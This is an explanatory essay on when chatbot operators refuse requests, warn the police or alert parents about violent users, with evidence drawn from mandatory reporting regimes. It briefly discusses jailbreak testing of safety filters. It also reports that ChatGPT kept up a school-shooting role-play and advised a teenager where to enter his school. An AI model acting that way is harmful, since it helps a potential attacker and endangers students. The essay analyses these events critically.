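Testing that finds no failures can still leave many undiscovered. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, testers of the same skill could still find one as often as about every 330 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards one in a brief first test. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the bounty programme for an earlier two-stage filter either, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable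 effort.

One missed answer isn't a catastrophe, however, because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all the answers is about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. They stress that the model is simplified and assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. In practice, a technique that works on one question may well work on the next, which would make the chance of getting every answer much higher.

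A refusal rate does not measure how many dangerous people the filter stops. If a service refuses 50,000 exchanges a day, its published rate is the same whether ten of them came from people trying to build a weapon or none did.

The harm done by false alarms is just as poorly measured. A refusal that leads a pupil to reword her homework question counts the same in the total as one that leads a scientist to give up on a possible treatment.

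## When do chatbot operators warn the police or a family?

Chatbot operators sometimes alert people who might be able to stop an attack, such as the police or a teenager's parents. They do this because refusing a request or closing an account doesn't stop somebody who has already decided to attack. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, people publicly disputed how strong the evidence should be before an operator calls the police.

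### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described gun violence over several days. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. Mint reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that employees saw the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and argued for alerting the police. OpenAI's leaders decided not to, and the company banned the account.

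Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI found that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account, and it gave the police that account too.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" based on what it could see in June 2025. It had since made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user who is planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police.

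O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts several months earlier, which was probably before the shooting. But she said only that OpenAI would refer the account if it were discovered "today", so the company may not have reviewed cases it had already closed. An operator that lowers its threshold can search its recent decisions for users who now qualify for referral.

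An invented example shows how much such a change can matter. Suppose users who are planning an attack mention each of the three details 60% of the time, and users who only fantasise about violence mention each 10% of the time. Suppose also that, within each group, mentioning one detail doesn't affect the chance of mentioning another.

| Details required for a referral | Planners referred | Fantasists referred |
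|---|---|---|
| All three | 22% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 65% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 94% | 27% |

An operator that requires all three details before reporting someone will report almost no fantasists but miss 78% of planners. OpenAI's reviewers presumably don't just count details, but looser criteria should still lead them to report more planners and more harmless people.

The word "imminent" may have mattered more than any missing detail. Even a reviewer who had foreseen the attack might not have called it imminent eight months ahead. OpenAI kept the word in the criteria it published in April 2026 but says it would now refer the account. Either its reviewers now interpret "imminent" more loosely, or the conversations showed a more immediate danger than OpenAI recognised at the time.

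### Why one miss doesn't prove the threshold was wrong

Any threshold that spares most harmless people will miss some attackers. To judge whether OpenAI's old threshold was too high, we need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming and what their users did next.

Suppose OpenAI had reviewed 500 accounts like this one and reported none of them. If only this user went on to attack anyone, the risk per account was 0.2%. If 20 of the users did, it was 4%. Under the invented costs in the earlier table of actions, calling the police was justified above a risk of 2%, so OpenAI would have been right not to call them in the first case and wrong in the second, even though the Tumbler Ridge attack would have happened in both.

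The public rarely hears about accounts that led to no known violence, but Mint describes one. A teenager in Texas would come home from school and ask ChatGPT to role-play him shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of his school, and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours and advised him where to enter the building. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and employees know of no violence by him since.

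Going by these descriptions, the Texas conversations were more specific than the ones that preceded the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Someone asked in 2025 which of the two users would become a killer might well have chosen the wrong one. But the outcome in Texas doesn't vindicate OpenAI, because if one in 20 teenagers who wrote such things went on to attack a school, most people would want the police to know about all 20.

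The employees who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge user were right about that user. To tell whether they were generally better judges than OpenAI's leaders, we would also need to know how many harmless users they wanted to report.

More known attackers would help only a little. The Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024, received a list of more than 30 mass-casualty cases in which attackers allegedly used AI, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. The list covers eleven models. But it contains only attackers, so it can't show how many other people wrote similar things and harmed nobody. Being on the list also doesn't mean that the operators had flagged these users beforehand.

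Researchers could get better evidence by following everyone whom OpenAI's staff reviewed for violence in 2025 but didn't report. They could search court records to see how many were later convicted of violent crimes. Asking the police would be more complete, but giving them the names would amount to a referral.

OpenAI could also test how much hindsight affects judgments of the Tumbler Ridge case. It could mix those conversations with others from the same months, remove the names, and ask reviewers who don't recognise them to rank the users by risk. If the reviewers ranked the attacker near the top, the warning signs were visible without hindsight. If they ranked the attacker in the middle, OpenAI could have caught this user only by reporting a large share of the others.

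Finally, someone would have to judge what the police could have done in June 2025, eight months before the attack. If they would have visited once and closed the case, a lower threshold might not have saved anyone.

### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI described its process in April 2026. Brian Fishman, its head of strategic risks policy, also told the Southport Inquiry that experts in the company's legal team make the judgement calls, according to HeadTopics.

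| Stage | Who or what decides | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Classifiers, reasoning models and other automated tools | No action, or a flag |
| First review | Trained staff, who read the conversation in context | Dismissal, a ban, or escalation |
| In-depth investigation | Staff with more context and expertise, using structured criteria | A rating of the overall risk |
| Referral | Legal experts, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | A report to the police, or none |

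OpenAI detected the Tumbler Ridge account and then banned it, so more sensitive detectors would not have changed the decision in June 2025. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems, but those systems did not fail in this part of the case. They are more relevant to the second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users failed to find until the attacker's name was public.

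OpenAI bans people for rules they have already broken, but refers them to the police because of what they may do next. Most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user.

An operator that bans a user without making a referral can no longer see what the user writes, so it won't learn whether a vague fantasy is turning into a plan, and nobody else knows there is anything to watch for. An operator that keeps the account open can go on collecting evidence, but its chatbot may help the user prepare. OpenAI says it has a zero-tolerance policy towards using its tools to assist violence, so it can hardly keep an account open for observation once it has concluded that the user is doing this.

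OpenAI now plans to act earlier in some cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will share information more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. OpenAI has not defined these signs and says it is still working out how to recognise them reliably.

### From 30 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

According to Mint, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year as of the summer of 2025. OpenAI later claimed more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The earlier rate was roughly four to eight a quarter, so referrals rose at least 27-fold and perhaps more than 50-fold.

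Some of the increase must come from user growth. Infobae's *OpenAI facturó USD 10.000 millones en tres meses* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, up from the roughly 800 million that The Decoder used in its 2025 calculation. That growth alone would have raised referrals by half, so referrals per user rose roughly 18-fold to 36-fold.

A lower threshold probably explains much of the rise in referrals, because OpenAI says it loosened its criteria. But the company has also worked on recognising warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several. With better detection, reviewers would see more real threats and make more referrals even under the same criteria. More people may also have discussed violence with ChatGPT in 2026, or discussed it more openly.

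The two figures may not count the same thing. The first comes from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper, and the second from OpenAI. If the company reports one user to the FBI and to a local police force, that could count as one referral or two. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say how many of the 200 concerned threats against particular people and how many concerned broader plots. OpenAI also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so we can't tell whether referrals jumped after Tumbler Ridge or had been rising for a year.

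OpenAI could isolate the effect of the new criteria by taking a random sample of the cases that reached its investigators in one quarter and having separate reviewers judge them under the old and new criteria. If the old criteria produced 20 referrals and the new ones 60, the new criteria would account for a tripling of referrals, and any increase beyond that would have other causes.

An exact count of the extra referrals wouldn't show whether the increase was good, because that depends on how many of the people referred were about to kill someone. If half were, the old threshold was disastrous, but OpenAI reported many harmless people to the police if only one in 1,000 was.

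### What happened to the people reported

OpenAI claims that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo reports that OpenAI supported this claim with links to two news stories. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

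The Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, a court would find it hard to tell whether he was confiding a plan or taking part in a story that ChatGPT was helping to write, as it did with the teenager in Texas.

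In another case, a Florida man talked to ChatGPT in March 2026 about killing his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Tom's Hardware reports that he pleaded guilty in August to charges that included making written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation. His plea doesn't establish that he would have carried out the threats. Even if he would not have, the referral may have helped the woman, because she could take precautions if the authorities told her about the threat.

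OpenAI also contacted the police about a pupil at a Tennessee high school whose chats looked like preparation for an attack there, according to Mint. Staff discussed this case and the Texas case at the same meeting, where they went through about ten cases to work out criteria for referrals.

We can't tell from these cases what share of referrals are correct. Journalists learn about a referral mainly when it leads to an arrest or somebody leaks it. If the police visited 150 of the 200 people, found nothing, and left, most of those visits would never make the news.

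### Should operators call the police more often?

The best argument for making more referrals, as some investigators at OpenAI wanted, is that the police can check things an operator can't, such as whether a user owns a gun or has threatened the same person before. OpenAI doesn't have to be confident that a user is dangerous if the police can find out. On this view, a referral is like another stage in a cascade, and the operator should pass on most of the doubtful cases.

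Canadian ministers also pressed OpenAI for similar changes after the shooting, and the company agreed to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police so that its referrals would reach them faster. In September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not alerting the police in June 2025. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, stresses that the claims are untested and that no court has yet applied a duty to alert the police to an AI company.

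OpenAI's legal team argued at the 2025 meeting that users deserved more privacy, reportedly echoing views Altman had expressed internally. The company also worried about the distress of an unannounced police visit. That concern is stronger if the household has had no warning than if the police can first telephone or speak to a school counsellor. An operator has little control over which approach the police take. It may think of a referral as a request for a second opinion, while the police treat it as a report of a crime.

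People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they expect the operator to call the police. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may be more willing to mention them to ChatGPT than to a doctor. If that person stays silent, the chatbot cannot calm them down or direct them to help, and the operator gets no warning. Nobody has published a figure for how many people this would affect.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, proposed a different remedy in the title of a March 2026 op-ed, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. One reason to favour transparency is that neither side can show that OpenAI's threshold is too high or too low without knowing whom the company chose not to report and how often the police found nothing. But transparency alone doesn't protect potential victims while that evidence accumulates. O'Leary promised to work with the Canadian government on both the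 referral criteria and transparency about reporting, so OpenAI did not treat them as alternatives.

Limited police capacity is a weaker objection at present. YouTube's head of public policy in Britain told the Southport Inquiry that the authorities would be overwhelmed if the company reported all the hate speech it removed, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's barrister doubted that the police would not want such reports. YouTube removes large numbers of hateful videos and comments every day, whereas OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter come to about two a day worldwide. OpenAI could report several times as many people without overwhelming any national police force, though this would not hold if it reported everyone it banned.

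A referral also helps only if the recipient acts on it. The Southport attacker had been referred to Prevent, the British counter-terrorism programme, three times before the murders, and the inquiry concluded that the authorities could and should have stopped him. More referrals from chatbot operators would not fix a failure to act on warnings, and might make it worse if serious warnings got lost among trivial ones.

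Psychotherapists in some places must warn others about a patient's credible threats. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI also told a federal court in California that it should not have to meet the same standard. A therapist has met the patient and has few enough patients to think about each one, whereas an operator has more than a billion users, and its staff will never read about most of them. The comparison is stronger once staff have read somebody's conversations and debated what to do, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2025.

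### What Anthropic reported, and under what rule

Anthropic has published no count of its referrals, but police records and news reports document several. On Friday 14 August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. on Tuesday 18 August, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's safeguards process had worked as intended.

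If he had planned to act that weekend, the warning would have come too late. Anthropic's system may not have flagged the conversation until Monday, so the delay doesn't prove that the company was slow to respond. But an operator that reports only imminent threats needs to find and review them within hours, or many will be over before it warns anyone.

Anthropic reported another user that autumn. Early on 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. The following night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to her arrest report, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human review team read them, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Tom's Hardware checked the court records, which list a felony charge dated 30 September for a written or electronic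 threat of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism.

The woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. She denied that she had meant to attack anyone, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, and a court has yet to decide whether she is guilty. Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, so the case may raise the question of whether a message to a chatbot is sent to anyone. If a company's reviewers count as "another person", any operator that reads flagged chats could make a private outburst a crime by reading it, and then report it.

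In November, Anthropic also reported the bomb threat from the man in Namyangju, which led the South Korean police to his home. In a fourth, less clear case, the police in San Antonio arrested a 22-year-old man over questions he asked an Anthropic chatbot on 11 August about shooting at a nearby elementary school. They acted on a tip from the FBI, but Tom's Hardware does not say whether the FBI heard about him from Anthropic.

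Two of Anthropic's rules might apply to these reports. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* cites the company's exception for emergencies involving death or serious physical injury. But as RMF24 explains, that exception is in Anthropic's rules for officials who request user data, and in the Florida case Anthropic acted without a request. The privacy policy that took effect on 10 September, with its broader standard of preventing serious harm, fits better. Anthropic had not commented on the case when Tom's Hardware reported it, so this is an inference from the wording of the rules.

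The passage in Anthropic's privacy policy, unlike OpenAI's criteria, doesn't require the harm to be imminent, so it would allow Anthropic to report a believable threat of harm next year. That doesn't show that Anthropic reports people on weaker evidence in practice. In all three cases where it is known to have made the report, the user had written an explicit threat against a specific target. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies explain what it may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold.

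In two of the three cases, the target was Anthropic or its chief executive. Any company would call the police if somebody threatened to shoot its staff, so these cases reveal little about how Anthropic treats threats against strangers. They may also make Anthropic look more willing to report users than it is.

### Telling a parent instead

A message to a parent usually does a harmless teenager much less damage than a police visit, so an operator can message a parent on weaker evidence. Under its published standards, for example, OpenAI calls the police about an "imminent and credible risk" to others, but it may notify parents when its system and human reviewers detect "possible signs of acute distress". The parents receive an email, a text message, a phone notification, or all three. OpenAI doesn't show them the conversation and tells them only what they need to know to keep their child safe.

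A parent may be better able than a police officer to judge whether an alarm is false. They may know that their daughter is writing a novel about a massacre, or that she has stopped eating and given away her clothes. But an alert could put a teenager in more danger if their distress is about violence at home, and operators can't easily tell which homes are violent.

OpenAI extended the alerts to violence in July 2026. It now notifies parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). It is also working on alerts for temporary pauses, which it may impose on users who repeatedly discuss violence. Neither alert requires an imminent or credible plan. If the Texas teenager did the same thing today and OpenAI banned him, his parents would find out if they had linked their accounts, even if the company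 again decided not to call the police.

These alerts wouldn't have helped in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025, a few months after it banned the account, and the user was 18 by the time of the attack. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let adults name a trusted contact who could be told when they might need support, but somebody planning an attack has little reason to name one.

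### Testing the alerts

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, tested these alerts in a study published in October 2026. Its Youth AI Safety Institute set up accounts for fictional teenagers aged 13 to 17 and sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to stop marketing it to minors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*.

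In *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, Raj reports that in one set of tests, researchers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts, then explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders in conversations lasting from five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert within an hour. Several weeks of wider mental health testing produced only four alerts, three about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Some came hours or days after the first serious disclosure.

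OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. It told the institute that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. If so, an account less than two hours old could not have alerted a parent, whatever the threshold, which would explain the result from the new accounts. The institute answered that it had tested accounts linked for both shorter and longer periods, and it stood by its findings.

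The objection explains the four alerts less well. They show that the system was working on at least some accounts, and a three-hour delay can't by itself explain an alert that arrives days late. But the reports don't give the number of conversations that deserved an alert after the controls were active. Four alerts would be a good result for five such conversations and a terrible one for 200.

Human review may explain some of the delay. OpenAI uses trained staff as well as an automated system to check for signs of distress, which should spare some families a false alarm but takes time. An operator could send an alert automatically when the system's score is very high and use reviewers only for doubtful cases. More parents would then get a frightening message by mistake, but fewer would wait until the next day to learn that their child is suicidal.

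The institute also tested whether ChatGPT itself pointed the teenager to help, a milder step than an alert. Clinical experts picked out 201 prompts that called for crisis resources. The share of responses that mentioned some kind of medical resource fell from 77% before the launch to 74% after it, and the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. With about 200 prompts, chance could easily explain the first drop, but less easily the second. The threshold for naming a hotline should be very low, because a teenager who doesn't need the number can ignore it.

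The institute gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings. Common Sense Media also has a stake in the subject because it sponsored a California law that will require parental alerts. These interests don't show who is right about the timing. OpenAI or the institute could settle that dispute by publishing when each pair of accounts was linked, when the teenager first mentioned suicide, and when the alert arrived.

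The reported alert results cover only conversations in which the fictional teenager was in trouble, so a system that also alerted parents about every harmless expression of sadness would have passed. To find out whether OpenAI's threshold is too high or its detector is poor, testers would also have to send ordinary teenage complaints about school, break-ups and parents, and count how many set off an alert.

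## What happens when reporting is made compulsory or easier?

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, some people wanted the law to decide when a company must report a threat. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* proposes that companies send the threats their systems flag to a national tip line, where experts would decide which ones the police should see. American law already works roughly this way for child abuse material, and many places require teachers, therapists or even every adult to report other dangers. People who risk punishment for staying silent will report on weaker evidence, so a duty to report lowers the threshold and usually produces more reports, but it is harder to establish whether it also finds more people in danger.

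### Child abuse images: 21 million reports a year

American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it, though they don't have to look for it. Van Dort notes that the fine for failing to report can reach $850,000 for a company with at least 100 million monthly users. A company that reports a harmless picture in good faith faces no such fine. Under the expected-cost rule, a company that is fined only for its misses should report almost anything doubtful.

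NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than 75% of them from five companies. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, up 69% from 75,027 in the same months of 2025. OpenAI made the 2026 reports at roughly 300 times the rate at which it recently referred users to the police over violence.

These totals count reports, not offenders or victims. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and it includes follow-up reports in its total. Only 48% of the images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Another 1.1 million reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had detected suspected abuse material in data for training AI models. None of these contained information that could help the police find an offender or a victim. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent.

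In 2024, Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children through the REPORT Act. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), platforms' reports of trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC considers the new figure a more realistic picture of the crime, and it may be right. But NCMEC doesn't say how many of these reports led the police to a child, so we can't tell how many more victims the wider duty helped to find.

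In 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of the reporting system, based on interviews with 66 people who work in or around it. The volume of reports overwhelmed the police, but their main difficulty was telling which reports mattered most. Two reports might each describe one uploaded image, and only an investigation would show that one of the uploaders was also abusing a child at home. Companies often left out basic information. If nobody at the company had looked at a file, the police usually needed a warrant to open it, so a company that saved its reviewers' time could take up much more of investigators' time. Estimates of the share of reports that led to an arrest in the United States ranged from about 5% to 8%.

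Germany's federal police, the BKA, check each report against German law. The figures for 2024 come from BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint release by the interior ministry, the police and the commissioner on child sexual abuse. Those for 2023 come from Bundestag (2025) and a BKA leaflet.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from NCMEC | 180,287 | 205,728 |
| Criminally relevant in Germany | 89,336 | 106,353 |
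| Share that was relevant | 50% | 52% |

About two-thirds of the additional reports in 2024 were criminally relevant. But the BKA forwarded cases to state authorities only about 16,000 times that year, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. Part of the gap is probably due to multiple reports about the same person and reports that didn't identify anyone.

Europe has also twice made much of the detection unlawful. EU privacy law allows platforms to scan private messages for abuse material only under a temporary exemption. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* states that its reports about EU countries fell by about 58% when scanning first became unlawful in December 2020. The exemption lapsed again in April 2026, and EU governments agreed in July to restore it until 2028. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reports that Germany's Federal Criminal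 Police Office (BKA) was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month in June and concludes that the lapse had changed nothing. But the monthly average in 2024 was about 17,000, so reports could have fallen by up to about two-fifths. The president of the BKA, quoted in its *Keine Entwarnung*, said that the lapse had opened a gap in detection. Neither side has shown how many abusers the police found or missed as a result.

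### Why "not criminal" doesn't mean the classifier was wrong

Companies report under American law and their own rules, while the BKA applies German criminal law, so the German figures don't show that classifiers are wrong half the time. In the BKA's release, the commissioner on child sexual abuse complains that grooming teenagers aged 14 to 17 online isn't yet a crime in Germany. An American company that detects an adult grooming a 15-year-old may have to report it as enticement. If the teenager lives in Germany, the police can correctly find no offence even though the detection was accurate.

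NCMEC also has a category for "exploitative" pictures, which show a known victim but may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Someone who collects ordinary photographs of a child who appears in a well-known abuse series may not be breaking the law, but most platforms would want to know about it.

Irish figures separate false positives from other reports that the police couldn't confirm. The Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and classed 471 as false positives, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which obtained the figures. Counting all 3,340 unconfirmed referrals as false positives would overstate the number about sevenfold. Even the 471 aren't all classifier errors, since companies also report content that users or staff find.

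### A father's photographs

A detector can also describe a picture correctly and still lead to a false accusation. In August 2022, the New York Times reported on a San Francisco father it called Mark. In February 2021, his small son had a painful swelling of the penis. A nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment, because the pandemic had closed many doctors' offices. Mark took them on his phone, which copied them to Google's servers. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered.

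Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, his contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, which Google also provided. He appealed and explained about the doctor, but Google refused to restore the account.

Google had also reported Mark, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in his account, including his messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but couldn't tell Mark because his phone number and email no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021. He asked Google again now that the police had cleared him, and Google still refused. The newspaper found that almost the same thing had happened to a father in Houston.

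The classifier correctly detected a child's genitals in the picture. The picture was harmless because a doctor had requested it, but the image itself didn't show that. The police could find this out and the company apparently couldn't, which is a good reason to let somebody outside the company examine doubtful cases. But the investigation helped Mark much less than it should have, because Google did not act on its result. A company that uses the police as a later stage in its cascade also has to undo its penalties when the police clear a user.

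### When every adult must report

Every American state requires certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse. By 2015, 18 states required every adult to do so. Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017), in *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse*, compared 15 states and territories with such a law to 30 without one, using official records of 204,414 children reported for physical abuse in 2013.

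The rates of reports and confirmed cases did not differ significantly between the two groups. But relatives, neighbours and other non-professionals made 20% of reports where everyone had to report, compared with 14% elsewhere. After adjusting for differences between the families, Ho and colleagues estimated that a non-professional's report had about a one in eight chance of being confirmed when it was voluntary, and less than a one in 15 chance when it was compulsory.

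The first result is weaker than it sounds. In the study's table, states with a universal duty to report had a median report rate of 51 per 10,000 children, compared with 32 in states without one. The median rates of confirmed cases were 4.1 and 3.6. Report rates varied so widely between states, from about 1 to 160 per 10,000, that 45 places were too few to show whether such differences were due to chance. States that passed these laws may also have differed from the others beforehand.

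Comparing the same place before and after a change in the law avoids some of these problems. Pennsylvania extended its duty to report to nearly every adult who works or volunteers with children, after the scandal over Jerry Sandusky, a football coach at Penn State University who had abused boys for years. ProPublica and NBC News compared the five years after the reform with the five years before. Western Australia is a more encouraging case. It began requiring doctors, nurses, teachers and police officers to report sexual abuse in 2009, and Mathews, Lee and Norman (2016) compared the three years before the law (2006–08) with the first four years under it (2009–12).

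| | More reports or investigations | More confirmed cases | Confirmed share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, all abuse and serious neglect (five years) | about 83,000 children | 6,000 | 7% |
| Pennsylvania, sexual abuse only (five years) | 12,600 children | none | 0% |
| Western Australia, sexual abuse (yearly average) | 1,786 reports | 167 | 9% |

After Pennsylvania's reform, the authorities investigated about 14 more children for each additional child they confirmed as a victim. Some of those additional victims may have been confirmed because the reform also broadened the definition of abuse. In Western Australia, confirmed cases doubled, from 160 to 327 a year, while reports nearly quadrupled.

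One likely reason for the difference is that Western Australia had no such duty for these professionals before, while Pennsylvania extended an existing one to people who were less likely to recognise abuse. The first reports a duty produces may be the best. Neither comparison included a similar place where the law stayed the same, so other changes may have contributed to both results.

Todd Stephens, a legislator who helped lead the Pennsylvania reforms, defended them by citing "6,000 kids who are getting help who might not have otherwise". Others replied that investigations frighten families, and that the extra reports may have made urgent ones harder to notice. In early 2015, an estimated four in ten callers to the state's abuse hotline hung up before anyone answered. The number of children who died or nearly died from abuse rose from 96 in 2014 to 194 in 2021. Officials attribute part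 of the increase to better record-keeping, and a fentanyl epidemic was also straining the system.

A falling confirmation rate doesn't prove that people are reporting weaker cases. Raz, in *Preventing Child Abuse*, cites studies suggesting that overburdened agencies confirm a smaller share of reports. An investigator with twice as many families to visit may close a real case for lack of evidence. Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) cautions that an unconfirmed report can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody could prove it. Its analysis of 2019 federal records found no overall relationship between the chance of confirmation and three kinds of reporting policy, including the universal duty to report.

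Laws can also increase reporting without threatening penalties. Some states require schools to teach children about sexual abuse. *Child abuse prevention education policies increase reports of child sexual abuse* found that these laws were associated with 22% more reports by school staff, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 48%. The chance that a report was confirmed didn't fall, so if both estimates are right, staff also reported about 22% more confirmed cases. Unlike a fine, which only makes adults act on evidence they already have, teaching children what abuse is gives adults better evidence.

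None of these studies shows whether the children were better off afterwards. McTavish and others searched for studies of whether mandatory reporting is effective and found none. Almost a decade later, *Mandatory Reporting (2026)*, a review of five decades of research, still describes it as unclear whether there is causal evidence of how these policies affect reporting.

### Therapists who must warn

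The duty on therapists resembles the chatbot problem more closely, because it concerns what someone says in confidence about a future act. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a therapist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person their patient threatens. Other states followed at different times, some requiring a warning and others only permitting one.

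In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared changes in homicide rates in states that imposed a duty to warn with changes elsewhere, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends. He estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by 5%.

His explanation is that the duty removes violent people from treatment. A patient who expects the therapist to warn someone may hide a threat or stop coming. A therapist who fears a lawsuit may avoid asking about violence or decline to treat dangerous patients. If therapy prevents some killings, fewer or less candid sessions could lead to more deaths than the warnings prevent.

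The size of the estimate is hard to believe. If one killer in ten would have been in therapy without the law, the law would have to increase killings by this group by half to raise all homicides by 5%. Homicide also rose and fell very differently from state to state in the 1980s and 1990s, partly because of the spread of crack cocaine, and state averages can't fully separate such changes from the effect of a law. Givelber, Bowers and Blitch also surveyed therapists in the early 1980s and found little sign that the Tarasoff ruling had discouraged therapists from treating dangerous patients. Their survey doesn't rule out that patients told therapists less, which therapists would have trouble noticing. Edwards's result is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how large the danger is.

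### School tip lines

The evidence for low thresholds is more favourable where people report voluntarily and trained staff sort the reports. Many American schools have a tip line that pupils can contact anonymously if a classmate talks about violence or suicide. The charity Sandy Hook Promise runs one such system, Say Something, in which crisis counsellors read each tip at any hour and can ask the sender questions. They immediately send tips about threats to life to the school and the police, and send less urgent tips only to the school.

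Thulin and colleagues studied about 18,000 tips to this system from one southeastern state between 2019 and 2023. About one in ten mentioned a firearm. The programme credits the tips from this period with 1,039 mental health interventions and with preventing 38 acts of school violence, including six planned attacks.

Six attacks in 18,000 tips is one in 3,000. That is a good rate if most tips lead to a talk with a counsellor, especially since many concern bullying or self-harm and are worth following up anyway, but it would be terrible if every tip led to a police raid. Nobody knows, however, how many of the 38 acts would have taken place without a tip.

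A randomised trial in middle schools in Miami-Dade County, Florida, is a fairer comparison. Pupils at schools that received the programme reported less exposure to violence than pupils at the other schools. The trial relied on pupils' own answers and was far too small to detect an effect on shootings.

### Would a reporting duty work for chatbots?

A law that brings in more reports can increase or reduce the number of real dangers found, depending on how many reports the recipients can investigate and how well they screen them. Suppose the police can investigate 1,000 reports a month and receive that many, 100 of them about real dangers. A new law then brings in another 1,000 a month, of which 40 are real. The police now have 140 real cases among 2,000 reports, and if they choose which to investigate at random, they will find about 70, down from 100. If trained staff first discard half of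 the harmless reports and mistakenly discard a tenth of the real ones, the police will find about 119.

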